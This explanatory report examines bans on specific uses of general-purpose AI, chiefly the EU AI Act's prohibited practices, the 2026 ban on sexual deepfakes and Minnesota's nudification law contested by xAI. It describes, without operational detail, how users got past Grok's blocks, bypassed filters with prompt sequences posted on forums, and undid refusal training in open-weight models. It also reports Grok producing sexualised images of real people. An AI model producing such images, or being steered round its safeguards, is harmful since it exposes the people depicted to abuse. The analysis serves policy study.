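# Bans on specific uses of general-purpose technology: compliance, relabelling, erosion and repeal

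## What is a ban on a use, and why is it harder when the tool is general purpose?

A ban on a use forbids one particular use of a technology but allows others. For example, water companies disinfect with chlorine, but a treaty forbids armies to use it as a weapon. More recent bans concern software. Some American cities have banned their police from using facial recognition, some schools have banned pupils from writing essays with chatbots, and companies that sell AI models publish lists of prohibited uses. Such bans have a long history in arms control, and their record is mixed.

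A ban on a use can be easy to enforce when the tool has only that use. A law against steel leg traps can be enforced in shops, because a leg trap does one thing and whoever stocks it is selling it for that. An AI model that can summarise a contract, describe a holiday photo and draft a threatening letter has general-purpose capabilities. They serve many ends, so their presence does not show how anyone uses them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adds that training fixes these capabilities, every product built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them.

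### A ban and its neighbours

A categorical ban forbids a whole class of conduct, and nobody weighs harms against benefits in each case. It can still have exceptions. A city that forbids police facial recognition except for unlocking officers' own phones has a categorical ban, because the council did the weighing once, when it wrote the exception. An officer cannot justify a search by arguing that it would do a great deal of good.

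A moratorium is a ban meant to be temporary. It ends on a set date, when a condition is met (such as the delivery of an expert report), or by a new decision. It can be as strict as a permanent ban while it lasts, but if it has an end date, its supporters must win a vote to extend it, whereas a permanent ban stays in force until its opponents win a vote to repeal it.

Under a licence, conduct is unlawful until an authority weighs the case and permits it for a particular applicant. A risk-based rule permits the conduct but attaches duties that grow with the danger, such as testing, record-keeping or human review. In practice these categories overlap. A ban with a dozen exceptions, each needing a judge's signature, is close to a licensing scheme, and a licence requirement has the effect of a ban if nobody ever obtains the licence.

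### What a prohibition can aim at

Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, Brazil, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom. None of the twenty hosts a developer of the most advanced models, so each has to govern systems that companies elsewhere built. The researchers sorted every prohibition they found by its target.

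A use prohibition bans a specific application or setting, whatever the system can do. For example, a rule might forbid police to identify people in photographs of protests. Enforcing it means detecting the conduct itself. A capability prohibition bans making or offering a system that can do a certain thing, such as name strangers from their faces, regardless of who uses it or why. An authority can test for that ability before the system goes on sale. An outcome prohibition bans causing a specified harmful result, such as exposing a demonstrator's identity to people who then harass them, whatever the design or intent. Enforcement has to wait for the harm and relies on incident reports and liability.

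Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions as of 30 July 2026: 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the use prohibitions were in binding instruments, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. This is because legislatures are used to regulating what people and companies do, and the prohibitions cluster where existing criminal law or online safety law could be used to enact them.

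The figures on detection are worse. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 percent do not specify who would notice a breach. Among the rest, more than half leave the regulated party to monitor itself, 30 percent do not clearly name a monitor, and only 14 percent, or about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor. None of the AI safety institutes that these jurisdictions have set up is among those monitors.

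Absolute bans do worst at specifying how violations will be detected, with 27 of 39 naming no mechanism. They tend to sit in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation, while conditional bans tend to sit in administrative regimes that already have a supervisor. A ban can still be enforced without naming a monitor, as the law against burglary is, because the police investigate burglaries. But burglars leave evidence such as a broken window, whereas somebody who puts a forbidden question to a general-purpose model usually leaves nothing that a victim could find.

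The testing that a capability prohibition makes possible also remains largely theoretical. Two fifths of the capability prohibitions specify a way of detecting breaches, compared with about half of the use prohibitions. No prohibition of any type defines the level of ability at which it takes effect, so a regulator could test a model before release and have no number to compare the result with.

The researchers counted rules as written and did not observe whether anyone enforces them. They left out the United States, China, court rulings, defence and national security. They also counted conditional bans and restrictions as prohibitions, along with categorical bans. About nine in ten of the EU's prohibitions are classed as conditional, probably including some bans that are categorical apart from their listed exceptions.

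### One question from two people

A blind woman at a family party photographs the room and asks an image-description model who is in the picture. A police officer uploads a photograph of a protest to the same model and asks the same question. Both get a list of names. The requests differ in who is asking, for what purpose and in what setting, but none of that appears in the wording of the question.

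The content of an image is only a limited guide to how the tool is being used. One image shows a birthday cake and the other shows placards, but the blind woman may have been on the march herself and want to know whether her son is in the photo. The officer may be working from a party photo that a suspect's cousin posted online.

A use prohibition forbids the officer's request and allows the blind woman's, as most people would want, but applying it depends on facts that the model does not have. A capability prohibition is much easier to check, but it denies both of them an answer. An outcome prohibition affects neither of them until a demonstrator is harmed and can trace the harm to the photograph, which requires learning that a search took place.

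In 2023, Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in Wellington, had early access to a version of ChatGPT that could read images. He used it through Be My Eyes, a start-up that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The software told him which bottle in a hotel bathroom was the shampoo. It later stopped describing faces, with a message that it had obscured them for privacy reasons. According to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, the model could recognise mainly public figures, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other OpenAI employees. OpenAI did not want to release a facial recognition machine, and laws in Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data. The company also worried about what the model might say about a person's gender or emotional state.

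Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) describes what blind users lost under the restriction. The company wrote that they wanted the basic description a sighted person gets by looking round a room, not identification. Without it, they found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. Blurring a face hides its expression as well as its identity, so a measure aimed largely at identification also removed description.

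The same function has since come back in another product. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Meta had removed code called NameTag a day after WIRED found it. The app was on 50 million phones, and Meta had said that the software "does not exist". *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that a month later Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was exploring several uses for face recognition, including a tool for visually impaired people. Helping the blind woman at the party is a good reason to build face recognition into the glasses, but the officer can then buy a pair too.

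### Purpose limitation and function creep

European data protection lawyers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Under the principle of purpose limitation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. A use ban permits every use it doesn't list, whereas purpose limitation permits only the stated purposes and those compatible with them.

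Purpose limitation applies to personal data, so trained models can escape it. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric conditions from patients' voices. The patients volunteer their recordings to improve treatment, and the researchers anonymize the data. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which uses it on people who call its telephone line. Because the model's parameters are anonymous data, the GDPR does not prevent the sale. The GDPR does apply when the insurer scores an applicant, but applicants who want a policy have little choice but to consent. The insurer could also hide the model inside a larger risk calculation, so that the predicted illness never appears as an output.

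Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. The first would let an organisation train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. The second would require anyone training a model on a dataset to prove what those purposes were and keep to them. This would also prevent the insurer from training its own model on anonymous recordings passed on by the hospital. They also want developers to register with a supervisory authority if their models lend themselves to high-risk reuse. They respond to the common objection that purpose limitation stifles open-ended research by arguing that a safeguard against abuse of the results makes such research easier to support.

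The proposal suits the hospital's model better than a chatbot, because the makers of the hospital's model can state its purpose in a sentence. A general-purpose model learns from text and images that millions of people produced for many different reasons, and its developer sells it for nearly any use. A stated purpose as broad as "answering questions" excludes almost nothing, but if regulators insist on a narrow one, the model can hardly exist in its present form.

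Function creep, the other older idea, is usually defined as the expansion of a technology beyond its original purposes. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that none had analysed it. He defined it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and for that reason open to dispute. Each step looks like a small extension of the one before, and only afterwards do people see that the system has become a different kind of thing. For example, a company installs a gate system to control who enters the site, then uses it to record attendance, then to check whether workers are wearing face masks. Koops recommends that operators regularly review what the system now does and, where it has crept, justify the change openly or make it more acceptable.

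Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that function creep is normal rather than exceptional, because developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and that the belief that design can control use helps it happen. Purpose limitation is also a weak safeguard on this account, because it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible with the original one and because police and intelligence agencies can override the principle in the name of national security. Kornweitz also gives a case in which the mere possibility of a new use put people at risk, though no function had changed. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the government, although Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data.

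Kornweitz has the stronger argument about general-purpose models, at least on the facts. Koops's definition requires a "proper activity" for the system to depart from, and a model sold for everything has none. A ban on a use partly fills this gap by marking one activity as improper, whatever the developer intended, which gives people a fixed point from which to notice drift.

### Four measures of whether a ban holds

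A ban can fail while it formally remains in place, or work well for years and then end, so this report measures four things separately. Compliance is how much the banned conduct falls among those the ban binds. If a city forbids its police to run protest photographs through face-matching software, compliance is the drop in such searches. Relabelling is continuing substantially the same conduct under a description that the ban does not cover, as when officers run the same photographs through the same software and log the work as "image comparison". Erosion is the weakening of a ban that formally remains in place, through new exceptions, narrow readings or non-enforcement. For example, the city council might allow searches for missing children, then for serious crimes, and then cut the post of the person who audited the logs. Lifting is the formal end of a ban, by repeal, expiry or replacement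 with other rules.

Compliance is hard to measure because people who break a ban have reason to hide it, and a general-purpose tool makes hiding easy, since a forbidden query can look like any other. There is often no baseline, because nobody counted the conduct while it was lawful. Counts of recorded breaches can also mislead, since a high number may reflect widespread disobedience or diligent inspection. Outsiders found the NameTag code by taking an app apart, but code on millions of phones is much easier to find than a single question typed by one officer.

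Even when the conduct does become less common, a ban may not be the cause. *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by Matthijs Maas, mentions that inventors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

Relabelling leaves records, but they are filed under the new name, and somebody has to judge whether the renamed conduct is substantially the same. Erosion has no date, and a year without prosecutions may mean that everyone obeyed or that nobody checked. The second is hard to rule out if the rule never named a monitor. Lifting a ban is the easiest to observe, since it usually leaves a vote or an expiry date, though the reasons for it can still be unclear.

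The surviving evidence is also skewed towards failure. Maas argues that people remember the visible failures of arms control and overlook the weapons that nobody built. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but neither is as famous as the bans that collapsed. Concealment has the opposite effect, making bans look better than they are, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Not every abandoned project is a success for a rule, because some governments gave up over cost, political instability or quarrels between departments. Maas concedes that the real motive is often hard to establish.

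## How is a ban written when the same system also has lawful uses?

A use ban has to describe the forbidden conduct precisely enough for a court to recognise it, while leaving the tool's other uses legal. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attempts this by listing prohibited AI practices. Most of the Act instead regulates AI according to risk. For example, a bank may use a "high-risk" system to score loan applicants if the bank and the system's maker meet certain duties. Testing and paperwork cannot make a practice on the Article 5 list legal.

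### The limiting words in Article 5

Seven of the original eight prohibitions cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it for its first use, including use by the company that built it. Both mainly concern the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market. The ban on use mainly concerns the deployer, who runs the system under their own authority, such as an employer or a police force. A breach can therefore happen when the system is sold, before anyone is harmed, or years later when a single deployer uses it.

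The rest of each prohibition mostly narrows it. The ban on manipulation has the longest series of conditions. It applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

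A sales chatbot that flatters a customer into buying an overpriced toaster fails the last condition, because losing thirty euros is not significant harm. A chatbot that deceives a widower into signing away his house probably meets all the conditions. The company could not defend itself by showing that it never meant to distort his judgement, because the effect is enough. But a regulator would have to establish what he would have done without the chatbot, which is hard to prove.

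The Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions only in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A call centre may not score its agents' voices for irritability, but Article 5 does not stop it from running the same software on its customers. The ban also covers putting a system into service "for this specific purpose", a qualification that matters for general-purpose tools. A chatbot's ability to guess from a photograph whether somebody looks sad does not by itself breach the ban, but a manager breaches it by uploading photographs of the staff to find out who is unhappy.

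The eighth prohibition covers only the use of facial recognition, and only when law enforcement uses it in "real time" in publicly accessible spaces. Even then, police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use beforehand, which comes close to a licensing scheme. The ban does not cover a police officer who uploads a photograph of last week's protest, because that search is not in real time.

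### What the Commission asked of general-purpose providers

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the draft text of its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain them. The guidelines are not binding, and authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. They are still the best guide to how regulators read Article 5 when a system has no single purpose.

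The Commission divides responsibility between deployers and providers. Deployers must not use any system for a prohibited practice or bypass the provider's guardrails to do so. Providers should not release a system, including a general-purpose one, that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or be directly used for a prohibited practice. The Commission expects them to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. They are also expected to rule out prohibited uses in their terms and tell deployers what human oversight the system needs.

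A provider that only writes "no emotion recognition at work" into its terms has probably not done enough. The Commission's guidelines leave how much more it must do to be decided case by case, depending on what is feasible and proportionate for the system. The guidelines also cannot add to the prohibited uses listed in Article 5, which had no entry for sexual images when a general-purpose chatbot began publicly generating images of women undressed at the start of 2026.

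### The Grok scandal

The chatbot was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around New Year, X users began replying to photographs of women and girls by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or undress them, and Grok posted the results in the same threads. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and X restricted the feature within weeks.

*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days after the launch of a new image editing feature, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The estimate comes from a single report. "Sexualised" is a wider term than "nude", so the figure is not a count of images that would break the laws described below.

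Grok edits photographs, and the function that removes a coat from a family portrait can also remove a shirt, though nobody had sold Grok for that purpose. By July, Minnesota and the EU had each enacted a ban meant to stop edits that undress people, and the two laws treat a company in xAI's position very differently.

### The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mostly delays and simplifies parts of the AI Act, for example by postponing the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also adds two prohibitions to Article 5, both of which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

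One ban covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable real person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. The person must explicitly and freely consent to the generation itself, so a woman who posts a beach photograph has not consented to anything a stranger makes from it.

Recital 12 defines the limits of the ban. (Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which cannot override them.) Intimate parts include the genitals, bare buttocks and women's bare breasts. Realism depends on the person's face, voice or body, whatever the scene around them, so a lifelike nude of a politician riding a dragon counts but a crude cartoon of the same politician does not. Apps for trying on clothes are outside the ban if they leave intimate parts covered,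 as are medical images made with the patient's consent. Changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture is also outside the ban, unless the edit exposes more of the person or changes the sexual activity shown.

The other new prohibition covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent. It has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which can cover police work and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. Providers need this exception because they can hardly show that their filters work without trying to bypass them.

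Recital 12 also clarifies that providers may keep developing systems technically capable of producing such material, so the ban does not cover capability alone. A provider breaks the ban only if its system meets one of two descriptions.

The simpler way to write the ban is to cover systems whose intended purpose is to generate the banned material. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so an app's marketing can be used as proof of that purpose.

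The other description applies whatever anyone intended. It covers a system whose design, training or functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and whose provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. After January 2026, the maker of a photo editor would find it hard to argue that it did not foresee the problem. "Reproducible" seems to exclude a result that nobody can get again by repeating the steps. Users must also be able to get the material without "significant technical modification", for instance by typing a request or pressing a button. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the provider sees or hears about. A provider with excellent filters at launch can therefore breach the ban later by ignoring complaints.

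A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material, whether the system is a nudify app or a lawful tool whose filters it has bypassed. An advertising agency that makes car posters with a badly protected image generator does not break the ban, even if the generator produces a nude by accident.

The deployer test also leaves out many of the people who make these images, because the AI Act does not impose deployers' obligations on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. The public debate was about people like the schoolboy who uses his phone to make a fake nude image of a classmate, but the Act does little against him directly. Ordinary criminal law has to deal with him, and recital 15 leaves it free to do so. The Act's ban works mainly by making the tool harder for him to find or by having it block his request.

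### What counts as a safeguard

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards for different stages of a system's life. Before training, a developer can clean the data, for example by removing sexual pictures so that an image model learns less about producing them. During training, the developer can teach the model to refuse. Once the system is running, guardrails can screen what users type, and classifiers can check each finished picture and block it before the user sees it. The provider can also limit what accounts can do, look for patterns of abuse, and run a notice and action procedure, through which outsiders can report an image and get a response.

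A provider need not adopt every measure in the recital. The measures must be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is weaker than the article's, which refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. A company defending a filter that usually works will therefore cite the recital against a regulator relying on the article.

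Some systems are meant for making intimate images, for example for adults who want pictures of themselves. Their safeguards should include a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. An "I have permission" checkbox would probably not be enough, because it records only the uploader's claim.

### Three systems under the test

A ban easily covers a dedicated nudify app whose store page promises to undress anyone from one photograph, because the promise shows its intended purpose and nobody needs to examine its filters. If the developer relabels the app an "outfit editor" without changing the software, the advertising is no longer strong evidence of that purpose, but the app still produces nudes on request and still has no safeguards. The test based on foreseeable outcomes was apparently written to cover relabelled apps like this as well as the large chatbots.

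Finding the developer may be harder than applying the test, since many of these businesses are small and offshore. The Commission therefore started with the services that lead users to the apps. On the day the ban began to apply, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to send requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep nudify apps off their services. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, app stores are often the main way users get to these apps. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the AI Act ban itself, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

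The ban covers other routes to sexual deepfakes less well. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search found 50 members depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them, 46 of them women. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 members had pages on what the researchers call gateway sites, which put a link to a nudify app next to the politician's biography or portrait. The operator of such a site neither makes the images nor supplies the AI system, so it is doubtful whether the ban applies. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to these sites.

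The longer test exists for general image generators with filters. The provider may keep a model that can draw naked people, and the dispute will be about its safeguards. Grok would probably have failed the test had the ban applied in January, because users got their pictures by asking in ordinary words. A generator that refuses ordinary requests but can be bypassed with an obscure sequence of forty prompts is more likely to pass. If somebody posts those prompts on a forum, the bypass becomes foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider has to address it.

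The third system is an open-weight image model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's involvement. Screening prompts and checking finished pictures are of little use because the software that does this runs on the user's computer, where the user can delete it. The developer also has no accounts to restrict. That leaves measures taken before release, mainly cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, but users can often undo refusal training by training the model a little further.

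Many cases could depend on whether that further training is a "significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation does not define. The training takes some skill, but people share the results as small add-on files, and the next person only has to download one. If downloading a file is significant, the original developer is probably safe, but if it is not, almost every capable open image model is at risk. Recital 12 makes some allowance for the developer's lack of control, since a provider's duty to take corrective measures depends on how it released the system, with "open-source releases" given as an example.

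It is also uncertain whether Article 5 covers a developer who publishes only a file of parameters. The article applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when something like a user interface is added. The developer can therefore argue that it has not placed a system on the market. Anyone who builds the file into a website that digitally undresses people certainly has, and is the provider of a system with a forbidden purpose. Writing in October, Shultz and colleagues wanted the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models too.

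### A standard without a pass mark

A company that has read the article and the recitals still cannot work out in advance whether its image generator is legal. Suppose its testers try a thousand ways of getting a nude picture of a real woman, and three work. Neither text settles whether safeguards that fail three times in a thousand are adequate. A regulator who ran the same tests would have the same problem. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap throughout their survey.

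The reference to the state of the art ties the standard to what the better companies do, and the standard can rise over time without a new law. But the reference helps less than it seems to. The standard could stay low if the whole industry's filters are poor, although a provider would still have to show that its measures sufficiently reduce the risk. A small firm may also not know what the state of the art is, since companies have reason to keep the details of their filters secret.

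Recitals 12 and 14 contain most of the EU legislators' answer. They tie the safeguards to the specific system because systems differ too much for one numerical standard. A phone app that edits one face at a time does not need the abuse detection of a service with millions of accounts. A fixed failure rate would also allow far more forbidden pictures on a large service than on a small one. If a filter lets through one in 10,000 attempts, a hobbyist's website might never produce a forbidden picture, while a service that receives 10 million such attempts would produce a thousand.

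According to recital 14, the ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, so it has to be proportionate. The legislators consider it proportionate partly because providers of ordinary systems only have to take reasonable and adequate measures. Requiring perfect measures would push providers to refuse nearly any picture of a human body, including the medical and artistic ones that recital 12 tries to protect.

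The law requires a serious effort rather than a guarantee, which is a good answer to a company that complains of unfair treatment. It helps the woman in the photograph less, because she needs somebody to decide that a particular filter was not good enough. The Commission could still set numerical thresholds, or at least a standard set of tests, without changing the law. It published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions on 2 December 2026 and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

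### Minnesota's stricter rule

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or piece of software from letting users "nudify" even one picture of an identifiable person. Nudifying roughly means creating a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. The penalty is up to $500,000, and according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), victims can also sue for damages.

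Minnesota's ban imposes strict liability, as Constantin (2026) explains in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. By xAI's account, a company is liable if a user manages to make a banned image, even if the company didn't know about the image and tried to prevent it. The statute has no safe harbour, a provision that would protect companies that take specified precautions. The same image generator could therefore be lawful in Munich, because its filters are as good as any other company's, and illegal in Minneapolis, because one user got past them. If a court counts each image as a violation, ten users who each made one could cost the company up to $5 million.

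Lawmakers voted 197 to 1 for the bill, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026. It was due to take effect on 1 August. On 27 July xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Keith Ellison, and two days later the company asked the federal court in Minnesota for an emergency order to stop the state from enforcing the law against it.

The company mainly argues that the statute violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It calls the law content-based because liability depends on what a picture shows, and American courts are especially suspicious of such laws. It also calls the law overbroad, meaning it punishes much lawful expression along with the unlawful kind. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law* lists some of the company's examples: shirtless men, harmless pictures of people in swimwear, and an AI-generated image of the politicians J.B. Pritzker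 and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

The EU's text would deal with the first two of these more easily than the third. It excludes pictures in which intimate parts stay covered, and it lists only female breasts. But it also lists exposed buttocks, which a sumo wrestler's belt does not hide, and recital 12 makes no exception for satire if the likeness is realistic, so Pritzker and Christie might have grounds for complaint under the EU's text as well.

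xAI also argues that it is on the right side of the issue already. Its terms forbid users to make nude or sexualised images of real people without consent, and it has begun suing users who it says evaded Grok's blocks. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), it told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections". In the EU that claim would be the centre of the case, and a regulator would test it. Under the Minnesota statute as xAI reads it, the claim is beside the point, which is the company's complaint.

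The state replied that the harm is serious and that legislatures can act against the tools that cause it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* refers to the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that products such as Grok's image tool generate. The state also moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the law is constitutional and that xAI has no standing to challenge it. At this stage, however, it focused mostly on the narrower issue of timing. A company that wants a law blocked during a lawsuit has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and xAI had waited almost three months after the Governor signed the law before suing.

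Judge Donovan Frank twice agreed about the timing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 31 July refused to block the law overnight because the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate, and the law took effect the next day. The US Justice Department filed a statement in the case on 18 August. It took no side on the injunction but argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law, and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The federal law on sexual deepfakes requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours, whereas Minnesota's is meant to stop anyone from making it.

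On 4 September Frank refused a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended the law for the rest of the lawsuit. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, and that a company that really feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. The company appealed the same day.

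The law apparently had some effect before the September ruling. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that Grok had already changed in the state. This is a point in favour of strict liability, since a company fighting the law in court still altered its product to comply. It does not show how many images the change prevented. Users could also have switched to another tool, or used Grok by appearing to be in Wisconsin.

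On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis granted xAI the injunction that Frank had refused. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. The court may have thought the law was probably unconstitutional, disagreed with Frank about the delay, or preferred to keep things as they were until it could hear the appeal. News reports describe the ban as paused, but xAI had asked only that the law not be enforced against xAI itself. If the order goes no further than that request, other companies still have to obey the law. The appeal was undecided as of the last reports, from early October.

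No court has yet ruled on whether a state can punish a company for an image the company tried to prevent. If courts decide that a state cannot, Minnesota legislators could keep most of their ban by adding a defence for companies with good safeguards. They would then have to decide how good those safeguards must be, as the EU must now.

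## Who can tell a banned use from a permitted one?

A safeguard can stop a banned use only if a person or a piece of software recognises the use. Several parties have a chance to do so. The developer trains the model and often runs it on its own servers. An app maker may build a product on the model, and a deployer puts the product into use. App stores and payment firms help to sell the product, and public authorities can investigate all the others.

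Article 5 lets a call centre score its customers' voices for irritability but not its agents'. If a manager uploads recorded calls to a speech-analysis app that runs on a general-purpose model and asks which speakers sound irritable, the model can receive exactly the same recording and question whether the manager is scoring customers or agents.

### What the model's developer can see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually lacks the context it needs to recognise misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so it could be sure of never writing a phishing email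 only by refusing to write emails at all.

They make the same point about biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately, then add the misleading framing themselves. A model also can't detect whether an essay question is homework. Users don't have to bypass any safeguard in these cases, so better safeguards of the usual kind would not help.

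Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material. It is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to make it. They also listed non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model cannot tell whether the person consented. Many developers refuse to make any nudes, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade, but refusing to write any emails would be absurd. A developer can do without the missing context if it is willing to refuse lawful requests along with banned ones.

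The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor never said that training models to refuse is useless.

Their argument is weaker for software agents, which can write an email, build the page it links to and send it. A model that does all three has most of the evidence. But criminals can do these steps separately. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts whose users posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. Several had used ChatGPT alongside other tools, including social media accounts, so OpenAI's model handled only part of each scheme.

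The EU's bans also differ in how much a single request reveals about whether a use is prohibited. In *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, OpenAI lists the original eight banned practices and tells customers not to use its services for them. One is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in a way that leads to unjustified treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated part of life.

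| Use that the EU bans | What the request can show | What else decides whether it is banned |
|---|---|---|
| Making child sexual abuse material | Almost everything | Narrow legal defences, such as police work |
| Making a sexual deepfake of an adult | That the picture exposes a person | Whether that person consented |
| Reading employees' emotions | That the user wants emotions read | Whether the people are at work, and any medical or safety reason |
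| Live face searches by police | That the user wants a face named | Who is asking, where the camera is and what the search is for |
| Social scoring | That the user wants people rated | How somebody later treats them |
| Harmful manipulation | A persuasive message | What the reader does and loses as a result |

A developer can act alone on abuse material. When a request involves social scoring or manipulation, possibly nobody can tell whether the use is banned, because the harm that makes it illegal has not happened yet.

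### When banned requests are rare

Even where banned requests look different from lawful ones, software will misjudge some requests, and most requests to a general model are lawful. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are for a banned use. A filter that catches 95 percent of the banned requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful ones would catch 950 banned requests and flag 99,990 lawful ones, so under 1 percent of its flags would be correct.

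On a dedicated nudify app where half of the 10 million requests are for banned images, the same filter would catch 4.75 million of them and wrongly flag 50,000 lawful requests, so about 99 percent of its flags would be right. On the general model, the filter would have to flag only about 1 lawful request in 10,500, while still catching as many banned ones, for even half of its flags to be right.

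A developer that blocked everything the filter flagged would refuse about 105 lawful requests for every banned one it stopped. Many of the refusals would probably fall on the same people, such as crime novelists, toxicologists and nurses, who may not know what happened. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had agreed to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns.

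Staff can check the flags before anyone acts on them. At two minutes each, the 100,940 flags would take one reviewer about 420 eight-hour days. Reviewers can correct the filter's misreadings, and will quickly see that a murder scene belongs to a novel. But they can't find facts missing from the request, such as who employs the speaker in the call-centre recording.

### Evidence from whole accounts

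Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to find misuse afterwards than to build a model that prevents it. An analyst can read hundreds of requests from one account and may be able to compare them with the finished product, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's text.

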